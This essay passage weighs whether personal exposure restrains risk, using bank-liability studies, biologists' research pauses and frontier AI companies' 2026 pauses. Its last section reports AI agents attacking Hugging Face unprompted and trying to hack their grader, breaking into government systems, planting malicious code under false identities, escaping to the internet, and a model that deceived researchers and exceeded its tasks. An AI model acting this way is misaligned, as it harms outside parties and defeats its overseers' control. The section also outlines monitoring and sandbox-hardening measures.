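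A made-up bank shows how the rule works. For every $90 of deposits, the shareholders have put in $10. Safe loans would bring in $103, leaving them $13 after they repaid the depositors. Risky loans would bring in $107 if they succeeded, leaving $17, but only $70 if they failed, leaving nothing. Let $p$ be the chance of failure. With ordinary limited liability, also called single liability, the shareholders gain on average from the risky loans when

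$$17(1-p) > 13$$

which holds for any risk below about 24 percent. Under double liability they must pay another $10 if the bank fails, so the condition becomes

$$17(1-p) - 10p > 13$$

and the limit drops to about 15 percent. If the true risk is 20 percent, single-liability shareholders will want the risky loans and double-liability shareholders will not. But $p$ is the risk as the banker sees it. If he thinks it is 5 percent, he makes the risky loans under either rule.

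### Bankers who married before and after a new law

Under the older rules in New England, a wife's money and goods generally became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take them. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have very different amounts to lose. Suppose each owes $10,000 after his bank fails, has $4,000 of his own, and married a woman with $20,000. The household that married before the law pays the full debt and has $14,000 left. The household that married after it loses his $4,000 and keeps her $20,000.

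Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880, comparing banks whose managers had married before a law took effect with those whose managers had married after. Their measures of risk included how much a bank borrowed for each dollar of its own capital, how promptly it admitted losses, and how many risky or fraudulent loans it made. They also looked at how the banks fared in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878.

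Banks whose managers had married after a law reducing their liability borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, took longer to admit losses, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression. These effects were strongest among bankers whose liability had fallen the most.

Men who married after a law passed were probably younger on average, and younger bankers may have been bolder anyway. But age alone would not explain why the effects grew with the reduction in liability, which was zero for a banker whose wife had brought no property. Men who married rich women may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment. It is still more reliable than comparing radiologists by date of entry, since their equipment and rules changed over the same years.

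The managers with more at stake admitted losses sooner, even though motivated belief could have made them slower to face bad news. But the protected bankers may have known about their losses and hidden them, in which case liability affected bankers' honesty rather than their beliefs.

### State banks in the Great Depression

Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, tested double liability itself on a larger scale. They compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Depression, up to February 1933, in six states with single liability and six neighbouring states with double liability. They matched areas in the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional reserve banks had responded to the crisis very differently, and compared banks of similar size. All the double-liability states had settled their rules by 1893, so lawmakers had not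 chosen those rules with the Depression in mind.

Aldunate and colleagues counted a bank as troubled if it closed permanently or temporarily, had to raise new capital to replace losses, or was taken over by another bank. Single-liability banks had a 29 percent higher rate of trouble. They were 20 percent more likely to close permanently and 69 percent more likely to need a takeover. Counting takeovers as trouble is reasonable, since the two banks wrote down some of their capital in 84 percent of the takeovers with usable records.

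Aldunate and colleagues used national banks, which had double liability in every state, to control for local conditions. If the Depression had simply hit the single-liability states harder, national banks there should have suffered more too. The result held after this adjustment. If liability explains the whole difference, double liability would have prevented a little over a fifth of the single-liability banks' trouble (29 of every 129 cases). That is a useful reduction, but many banks failed even with double liability. More than a third of the commercial banks that existed in 1929 disappeared during the Depression, although most American banks had double liability.

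Shareholders made the extra payment only after a bank had failed, so unlike extra capital it could not prevent the failure. Any effect on failures must have come from a change in people's behaviour, possibly that of the bankers, who typically owned many shares in their own banks. In 1928 the single-liability banks had not borrowed more or kept less cash than the others, so any extra risk they were taking did not show on their balance sheets. Aldunate and colleagues suggest that they may have made riskier loans. They may also have taken greater risks after their first losses, which economists call "gambling for resurrection". A shareholder whose stake is nearly worthless has little reason to avoid a long shot, unless a failure would cost him another $100 a share.

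Depositors may explain some of the difference instead. They had less chance of getting their money back from a failed single-liability bank, so they may have withdrawn it sooner, which could have brought down banks no riskier than their neighbours. Depositors can also weaken the rule's effect, because they have less reason to watch the bank if they expect the shareholders to pay.

Earlier studies disagreed, perhaps for these reasons. One used totals for whole states from 1892 to 1930 and found that single-liability banks failed more often in ordinary years but less often in crises. Another found that New York City banks with limited liability had less volatile assets between 1929 and 1933. Aldunate and colleagues' evidence is more convincing than the state totals because they followed individual banks and matched them carefully, but it comes from one study of one crisis.

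Congress created federal deposit insurance during the crisis, and states soon repealed double liability. Many of the people who had to pay were ordinary shareholders who had never run a bank and were already short of money, and their resentment became a political movement. Liability therefore fell only partly on the people who made lending decisions. Directors and managers paid, but so did investors who probably had no part in lending.

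### The bank chiefs of 2008

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 produced the opposite result. Many people blamed the crisis on executives who took the profits of risky lending and left others with the losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, measured the shares and options that the chief executives of 95 large American banks held in their own companies at the end of 2006. The median holding was worth $35.6 million, and the typical executive held about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held more than $1 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers more than $900 million. Both banks collapsed in 2008.

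Banks whose chief executives had more to lose did worse in the financial crisis, the opposite of what would be expected if a personal stake made executives careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each stake by how many dollars the executive would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1 percent. After controlling for bank size, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of that figure (roughly the difference between a typical stake and a fairly large one) was associated with a shareholder return 9.6 percentage points lower from July 2007 to December 2008. Return on equity was about 10.5 points lower.

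When Fahlenbrach and Stulz used the percentage of the bank that the executive owned instead, the relationship was weaker and usually not statistically significant. They also found no relationship for the stakes of the next four highest-paid executives. The stakes may not have caused the losses, because an optimistic executive might both keep more shares and approve more risky lending. The evidence that large stakes failed to protect banks is much stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

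Fahlenbrach and Stulz then asked whether the executives had seen the crisis coming. Executives who had could have sold their shares. In most quarters of 2007 and 2008, chief executives sold only about 2 percent of their holdings, and new stock grants roughly replaced what they sold. More than three-quarters reported no such sales. They could also have hedged against a fall in the share price, but American rules required them to report hedges, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no reports. The chief executives lost an average of about $31 million on their shares, roughly half of what the shares had been worth, and the median loss was about $5 million. Most of their options were also no longer worth exercising.

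Fahlenbrach and Stulz reasonably infer that the executives did not expect the disaster and had taken risks that they thought would benefit shareholders and themselves. Companies commonly required a chief executive to hold shares worth three to five times his salary, but the median chief executive held more than 25 times his, so most of the holding was voluntary. Fear of prosecution for insider trading might have stopped some from selling, and a large sale could have alarmed investors. Some may also have felt that they had to keep lending because investors would punish a bank that stopped growing, but that would not explain why they kept so much of their own money in their banks.

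The figures can't show that the executives thought there was no danger, because an executive who saw a one-in-ten chance of collapse might still have considered his shares a good investment. Most of them also didn't face ruin, since they had already received large cash bonuses and the median loss on shares was small compared with the median holding of shares and options.

### Why liability worked in one case and not the other

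The made-up bank helps reconcile the two results. Double liability adds a penalty for failure without adding to the reward for success, so it lowers the highest risk a banker will accept. An executive who owns ten times as many ordinary shares gets ten times the profit and ten times the loss, so if he cares only about his average return, his limit stays at 24 percent. Most people dislike putting all their wealth at risk, so a large stake should still make an executive somewhat more careful, but it also gives him a strong interest in the gains. AI executives who own shares in their companies are in a similar position, except that in the worst case they would also lose their lives.

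The larger difference is probably in what the bankers believed. The New England bankers knew that some loans were riskier than others and that a failed bank could cost them their homes, so the law changed how they weighed a danger they could see. The bank chiefs of 2006 mostly seem to have thought that their investments were sound. Raising the penalty for a disaster has little effect on someone who considers the disaster almost impossible. A larger stake should in theory have encouraged them to look harder, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz say the executives had stronger incentives than most people to understand the risks, but the incentive was not enough.

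### Ruin, death and a loss that everyone shares

Financial ruin is only a rough substitute for death. A ruined banker could start again, and the law capped what a shareholder owed. Death is a much larger loss, so fear of it might restrain people more strongly than fear of financial loss. But the studies don't measure how much more cautious people become when they risk their lives instead of their money. Bankers also knew of many past failures, including many in their own towns, which made the danger easier to believe in than one that has never happened.

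The bigger difference is that double liability charged a shareholder only when his own bank failed. A careful banker could usually avoid paying, though a panic might ruin him anyway. The law would resemble a catastrophe that kills everyone only if every banker had to pay whenever any bank failed. With twenty banks, each with an independent 5 percent chance of failing, every banker would then have a 64 percent chance of paying. Making his own bank perfectly safe would lower a banker's chance only to 62 percent, whereas under the real rule it would have lowered it from 5 percent to zero.

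Koudijs and Mulder (2024) found that another form of pay that exposed bankers to losses was associated with healthier company balance sheets. Consistent with this reasoning, they conclude that such exposure can improve incentives when it concerns specific risks attributable to the banker personally. Extinction, by contrast, would affect everyone, not only the developer who caused it.

An AI developer's conduct is also weaker evidence of her beliefs than a banker's is. A bank chief who feared a crash could sell his shares and keep his job, so his decision to hold them is evidence that he did not expect one. An AI executive who fears extinction cannot escape it by selling shares. She may carry on because she doesn't believe in the danger, or because she believes in it but thinks that stopping would not save her.

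## Researchers who stopped: recombinant DNA, H5N1 influenza and mirror life

The New England bankers who had more to lose lent more carefully, but biologists have occasionally stopped work that they thought could harm them and many other people. They did so with recombinant DNA in 1974 and with H5N1 bird flu in 2012, and since 2024 a group of them has asked everyone not to build "mirror" bacteria. These cases support the optimists' claim better than any others.

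### Berg's postponed experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use a virus to carry new genes into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. He planned to join its DNA to that of a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. If SV40 could cause cancer in people, the bacteria might spread it. In June 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

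Berg asked other scientists what they thought, and that autumn he told his co-workers to postpone putting the combined DNA into *E. coli*. One of them left for another university the next spring, and the group never set a new date. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says he held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. It also says that he had never planned to put the DNA into bacteria. If so, he gave up less than Fredrickson's more detailed account implies.

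This is the clearest case of a researcher's own exposure contributing to restraint. But Berg had been just as exposed before Pollack, an outsider, telephoned and made him think about it. Others in the field were in more of a hurry. That August, James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who then ran Cold Spring Harbor, demanded samples of another SV40 hybrid from Andrew Lewis, a young government virologist. Lewis wanted recipients to accept certain precautions first. His employer, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later required a signed agreement, which a number of researchers broke.

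In January 1973 Berg organised a conference on the dangers of tumour viruses, where researchers found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in people. Francis Black of Yale argued that controlling cancer might be well worth the deaths of "five or ten people". Watson replied that the dead might have no connection with the research and no share in the fame it brought.

### The moratorium of 1974

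By then the technique had become much easier. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to make new plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. When Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy gave the task to Berg.

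Berg's earlier decision to give up his tumour-virus experiment had not removed the danger, because other people could do it. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the scientists who asked Cohen for plasmids were planning the same kind of experiment that Berg had given up. He was "really shocked". In the race models' terms, one laboratory's restraint had achieved little, and Berg needed the others to stop too.

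In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or in other viruses. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists would have to postpone, and perhaps abandon, worthwhile work. Boyer, Cohen and Watson were among the eleven who signed, so some of the people best placed to do the experiments were giving them up. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped work he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum urging stricter limits.

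Everyone seems to have complied, although many scientists disliked the request. One reason may be that biologists had little to gain by violating it, since they earn credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed them. The NIH also funded most of the research in the United States. And the letter asked scientists to wait only until they had met to assess the danger, which they did seven months later.

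### Asilomar and the rival explanations

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. By then Watson wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Sydney Brenner, a biologist working in Britain, asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard. He also promoted biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning the participants agreed that work should proceed with safeguards, with only four or five voting against the final statement.

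The NIH turned the statement into rules in July 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological containment. At the second biological level, about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so about ten would have survived a spill of that size. The NIH began to relax the rules at the end of 1978. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health.

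The scientists also had reasons for caution unrelated to disease. Dworkin (1978), a lawyer who spoke at the conference, recounts in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* that on the third evening he told the participants they might be liable if their work injured anyone. He found that this frightened them about as much as escaping germs frighten the public. He thought the only policy considerations they understood were "the twin terrors of personal liability and external control". Several drafters of the statement told him that the lawyers' session had strongly influenced it.

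The timing limits how much these fears can explain. Berg postponed his experiment in 1971, when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of it, and the moratorium was seven months old when Dworkin spoke. Fear of liability may have made the rules stricter, but it probably did not cause the pause. Fear of legislation is a more likely cause, since speakers at Asilomar said repeatedly that they had to avoid outside control. But the scientists had drawn the public's attention to the danger themselves, and Dworkin doubted that any of the organisers was better off than if he had "left well enough alone". Berg says the main motive was to protect laboratory staff, the public and the environment, which is plausible, though he had reason to remember it that way.

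Whether the scientists would have stopped for good is less certain. Grace (2015) points out in *The Asilomar Conference* that they wanted to continue their experiments and avoid regulation, and that many thought nobody should constrain science. She doubts that a general sense of moderate public risk would have overcome these pressures. The pause shows that researchers will wait a few months to find out whether a danger is real, but not what they would have done if it had been.

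### H5N1

By 2012 H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it almost never spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could start to. In 2011 each team produced an altered virus that spread between ferrets through the air. Influenza affects ferrets much as it affects people, so the altered viruses might have been able to cause a pandemic, although a ferret experiment can't prove it.

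That December an American government advisory panel urged the two teams not to publish key details. They agreed reluctantly, according to Canadian Poultry's *Scientists Behind Lab Bred Bird Flu Suspend Research For 60 Days*. On January 20, 2012, they and other flu researchers, 39 in all, announced a 60-day pause. Bio-IT World's *Flu Researchers Voluntarily Pause* (2012) quotes the pledge, which covered research that would make H5N1 "more transmissible in mammals". They also stopped experiments with the viruses they had already made, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), but could continue other work on H5N1.

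The researchers extended the pause so that governments could review laboratory safety. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists with their governments' approval should resume. The safety reviews had not produced a common standard. Dutch advisers still accepted the original conditions in Rotterdam, an enhanced version of the second-highest containment level, whereas Canada required the highest. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over because, they wrote, its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some research of this kind, a ban it lifted in December 2017.

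Fear for their own lives explains little of this pause. The researchers had been exposed to the virus throughout the experiments, though under strict laboratory precautions, and had carried on. When they stopped, about a month after the government panel's advice, the criticism had changed but their exposure had not. The Independent quotes their letter as referring to "a perceived fear" that the viruses might escape, which suggests that they thought the fear exaggerated. They also had less to lose by stopping than a year earlier, because both teams already had their main result.

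### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses one form of each almost exclusively. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, all of these molecules would be reversed.

Researchers fear that the immune system would hardly detect a mirror bacterium. Receptors on immune cells recognise bacteria by the shape of their molecules, and mirror molecules would not fit many of these receptors. Immune cells also cut up a bacterium's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies, but their enzymes cannot easily cut mirror proteins. Outside the body, the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail to control it. A mirror bacterium would grow poorly at first because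 it could not digest much of what other bacteria eat, but it might survive on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form.

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell, but Common Dreams reported that she "changed track" in 2023. In December 2024 she and 37 others, including Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and Belkaid, 2024), accompanied by a 299-page technical report. Several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times (*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*). They thought that building one was at least a decade away. Adamala told Scientific American that it would not depend on a breakthrough that might never happen (*Creating 'Mirror Life'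 Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Craig Venter, who led the team that built the first bacterial cell with a synthetic genome, said that a halt was warranted until scientists understood the risks better (JCVI, *Risks of mirror bacteria*).

The warning has held up fairly well. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at Venter's institute, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea, according to Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). Official bodies have since taken up the question, and kz24.news' Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни* summarises their findings, though only briefly. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror cells could in some scenarios spread past natural barriers, with potentially catastrophic results. The World Health Organization estimated that the technology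 was at least about a decade away. In July 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore on September 28 to discuss the subject.

British government advisers were more doubtful. They noted that mirror molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so neither effect is certain. Scientists also have to decide which research to stop. The signatories want work on mirror molecules to continue because it could lead to longer-lasting drugs. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would be very useful for making such drugs but would also be a large step towards a living cell.

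Of the three cases, mirror life comes closest to shared catastrophic exposure, because the feared organism could kill its makers along with everyone else. Adamala and others believed in the danger and changed what they did. But the goal they gave up was distant, and most of them could turn to closely related work.

### Why stopping was possible

| Case | Who was exposed | Who proposed stopping | What researchers gave up | How long | What ended it |
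|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg's experiment, 1971 | Laboratory staff first, perhaps the public | Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory | One step of one project | Indefinitely | No clear end |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Laboratory staff and the public | Berg and ten other scientists, several of them doing such work | Two types of experiment | Seven months | The vote at Asilomar, followed by containment rules |
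| H5N1, 2012 | Laboratory staff and the public | The researchers, after outside criticism | Experiments on spread between mammals | A year | The researchers' own announcement |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Everyone | 38 scientists, some of whom had wanted to build it | A goal at least ten years away | Continuing in late 2026 | Not ended |

In each case, few laboratories could do the work, so a small group could speak for most of the researchers involved. Each group could describe a specific way the harm might happen, such as a gut bacterium carrying a tumour virus, and could continue other research in the meantime.

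These features made the four conditions easier to meet. When few laboratories can do something, one group's decision to stop removes more of the danger. A specific mechanism makes the danger easier to believe. Stopping is also easier when researchers have other interesting work or when the payoff is distant, as it was for mirror life. A distant payoff doesn't explain the 1974 moratorium, though. According to Berg, scientists at the time of Asilomar predicted that recombinant DNA would soon yield important drugs and better crops. Without such features, exposure has often led to much less restraint. Bacteriologists who saw colleagues die of laboratory infections mostly went on working with the same microbes, even though the danger was proven, while that of recombinant DNA was hypothetical. The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 described its dangers precisely, but the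 decision belonged to a government that feared a rival.

A rough calculation shows why fear for oneself is unlikely to be the main explanation for the moratorium of 1974. Many of the scientists thought that a disaster was very unlikely. Suppose one of them had 40 years to live and put the chance that an experiment would kill her at 1 in 10,000. She stood to lose on average

$$\frac{40 \times 365}{10{,}000} \approx 1.5 \text{ days}$$

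of life, which hardly justifies putting off important work for months. But suppose the same accident would also kill a million strangers with as many years left, and she cared about each of them a thousandth as much as she cared about herself. Her expected loss would be about 1,000 times larger, or four years, and waiting would be an easy choice. Even slight concern for other people can therefore outweigh fear for oneself when a danger is small but widespread.

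We chose these three cases because researchers stopped, and nobody has counted the fields with the same features where researchers carried on. Grady (2012) reported on the H5N1 pause in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* and called suspensions of biomedical research "almost unheard of". The only earlier American example she gave was recombinant DNA, although thousands of researchers had caught diseases from their own work by 2012.

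## Frontier AI developers: stated fears and observed restraint

In 2026 AI companies also held back some of their work. OpenAI twice paused parts of its training and cancelled a planned release, and Anthropic put off training its next large model. Unlike the biologists who gave up mirror life, these companies had strong competitors and expected to make money soon. But some of their leaders had been saying for years that the technology might kill everyone, so their conduct is the most direct test of the optimists' claim.

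### What AI leaders say about the danger

In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance that humanity would die out within a year of AI reaching roughly human ability. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk called AI "far more dangerous than nukes" before he founded xAI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance that something will go "quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares collect these statements in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It.

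The statements are hard to compare, because Amodei's range includes disasters that most people would survive and Legg's goes from unlikely to a 50% chance. But even the lowest figure is more than ten thousand times the three-in-a-million limit that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb.

Other researchers also take the danger seriously, though most are less worried than Amodei. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, yet about two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The survey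 took place well before the incidents of 2026, and it covered researchers in general rather than the people who run AI companies.

Some critics think the leaders' warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the companies more often play the danger down. They say that Altman, testifying to Congress in 2023, listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns but left out the threat to humanity's existence. As they point out, a leader's motives for mentioning a danger don't affect whether it is real, but they do affect whether his words are good evidence of what he believes. Altman's 2015 statement came before he had an AI company to promote. But Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that an executive at that time could attract tens of millions of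 dollars from worried funders by calling AI a threat to the world.

### Why people who fear AI build it anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares think several things keep the developers going, including greed. The first is normalisation. Engineers usually design a bridge so that its chance of serious failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000, while AI researchers casually exchange double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of doom. Amodei's lowest figure is 10,000 times the bridge engineers' limit. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with anaesthesia, which for more than two decades killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000. That was over a hundred times today's rate, and anaesthetists seem to have got used to it. The example shows that a skilled profession can tolerate a needlessly high risk, but the risk fell on patients. The resigned pilots of O'Rourke's night-fighter squadron are a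 closer comparison, because they accepted a high risk to themselves.

They also blame optimism. If a contractor who had never built a bridge put the chance of trouble at 20 percent, that would probably be a reassuring guess. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so the developers trying to build one are in the same position.

Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares point to who started the companies. In 2015, anyone who said seriously that AI might kill everyone got puzzled looks, and the people who found the danger unacceptable did not found AI companies. The founders were people who had found some way to convince themselves that it would be fine. This is the most convincing part of the explanation because it doesn't require guessing what executives privately feel, while Yudkowsky and Soares offer much of the rest as guesswork. But it would also hold if the founders were right, since people who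 correctly thought the danger was manageable would also have been the ones to start companies.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He founded Anthropic partly because he believed its example would make other companies safer, leaving the total risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

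Amodei explains in his reply why he doesn't regard a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe as a reason to give up. A bridge engineer can also reduce the danger by working carefully, but she would still not open a bridge with a 10 percent chance of collapse. Amodei's case therefore depends heavily on what he expects to gain and on what he thinks others would do if Anthropic left the field.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Someone with that history may fear slow medical progress as much as fast AI. Even his upper estimate of the risk, 25 percent, is below the 50 percent limit that the life-years rule gives a person who expects AI to double her remaining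 years. Nothing in his essays suggests that he reasons from his own lifespan alone, but the hope of a cure makes the danger weigh less than it would if he expected only money.

A few people in the field do not see human replacement by AI as a loss. According to a published account of a quarrel between them, Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life of the future. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Someone who sincerely held this view could fully believe in the danger and still not be restrained by it, because the weight condition would fail. Nobody seems to have counted how many developers agree with Page and Sutton.

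*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Their position is milder than Sutton's because they expect people to survive. Still, they have less reason to slow down than someone who thinks losing control would be fatal. Others strongly contest the idea, and Amodei has rejected the notion that people should surrender their free will to AI.

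### Accidents that fell on outsiders

AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have so far mainly harmed people outside the companies that build them. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. Amodei writes that they sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program grading them.

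In June another OpenAI agent met obstacles while researching Australian health spending and got into four government systems. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that the first system was a portal of aggregated statistics, which officials keep separate from individual patients' claims, and that OpenAI took almost three months to report the intrusion. The same article describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real, unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst cases an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

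By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's executives and staff lost time and reputation but were in no physical danger, much like the managers who approved Challenger's launch. Human extinction would be different because it would kill the developers too.

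Accidents that hurt only outsiders can still affect what insiders believe about their own danger. Amodei says the Hugging Face attack was one of two things that convinced him to call for slower development. The economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the scale would grow from there. Test pilots also learned about their own risk from other people's accidents, although those accidents usually killed a colleague.

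### The pauses of 2026

At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said Anthropic had earlier delayed the release of its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was not sure how safe the new technology was. The model came out in March 2023, after ChatGPT.

The Hugging Face attack prompted the first of OpenAI's two pauses. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. Some of that work soon resumed under tighter controls. On August 7 the company determined that its next model, Astra, might have a "Critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, the highest danger level in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it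 intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to *Path to Astra*, a September post.

OpenAI also added precautions that will outlast the pause. It put stronger barriers between untrusted code and the internet and expanded automatic monitoring of its models' activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

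Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic said in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

On September 20 an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Then it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and cut off internet access. Training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

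During the same pause, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on the intended October release date.

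On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, was moving more than 100 other staff, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted would recover some of the lost time. He said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

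Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help.

| Episode | Trigger | Length | Cost to the company | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
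| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, before March 2023 | Doubts about a new technology's safety | About six months | A later start in the market | Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses some training, July to August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack, then evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks for models meant for release, longer for the largest run | "Great cost and delays", by its own account | OpenAI |
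| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments, August 2026 | Followed break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks | Lost training time in those environments | Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September 2026 | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | A "real competitive cost", by its own account | OpenAI |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in internal tests | Successor came out on November 17 | An October release | OpenAI |
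| Anthropic postpones pre-training, November 2026 | No incident; a higher standard for safety and security | At least six weeks | A later flagship model | Anthropic |

### Fear, harm to others, law or reputation

In each of these episodes, the company made the decision itself, and no law seems to have required it. Embarrassment and the prospect of regulation must have mattered, since newspapers and governments were watching closely by August. OpenAI's August post is mostly about break-ins, data theft and models that escape their restrictions. The most likely explanation for OpenAI's two pauses is harm to outsiders and the damage such harm does to a company's reputation.

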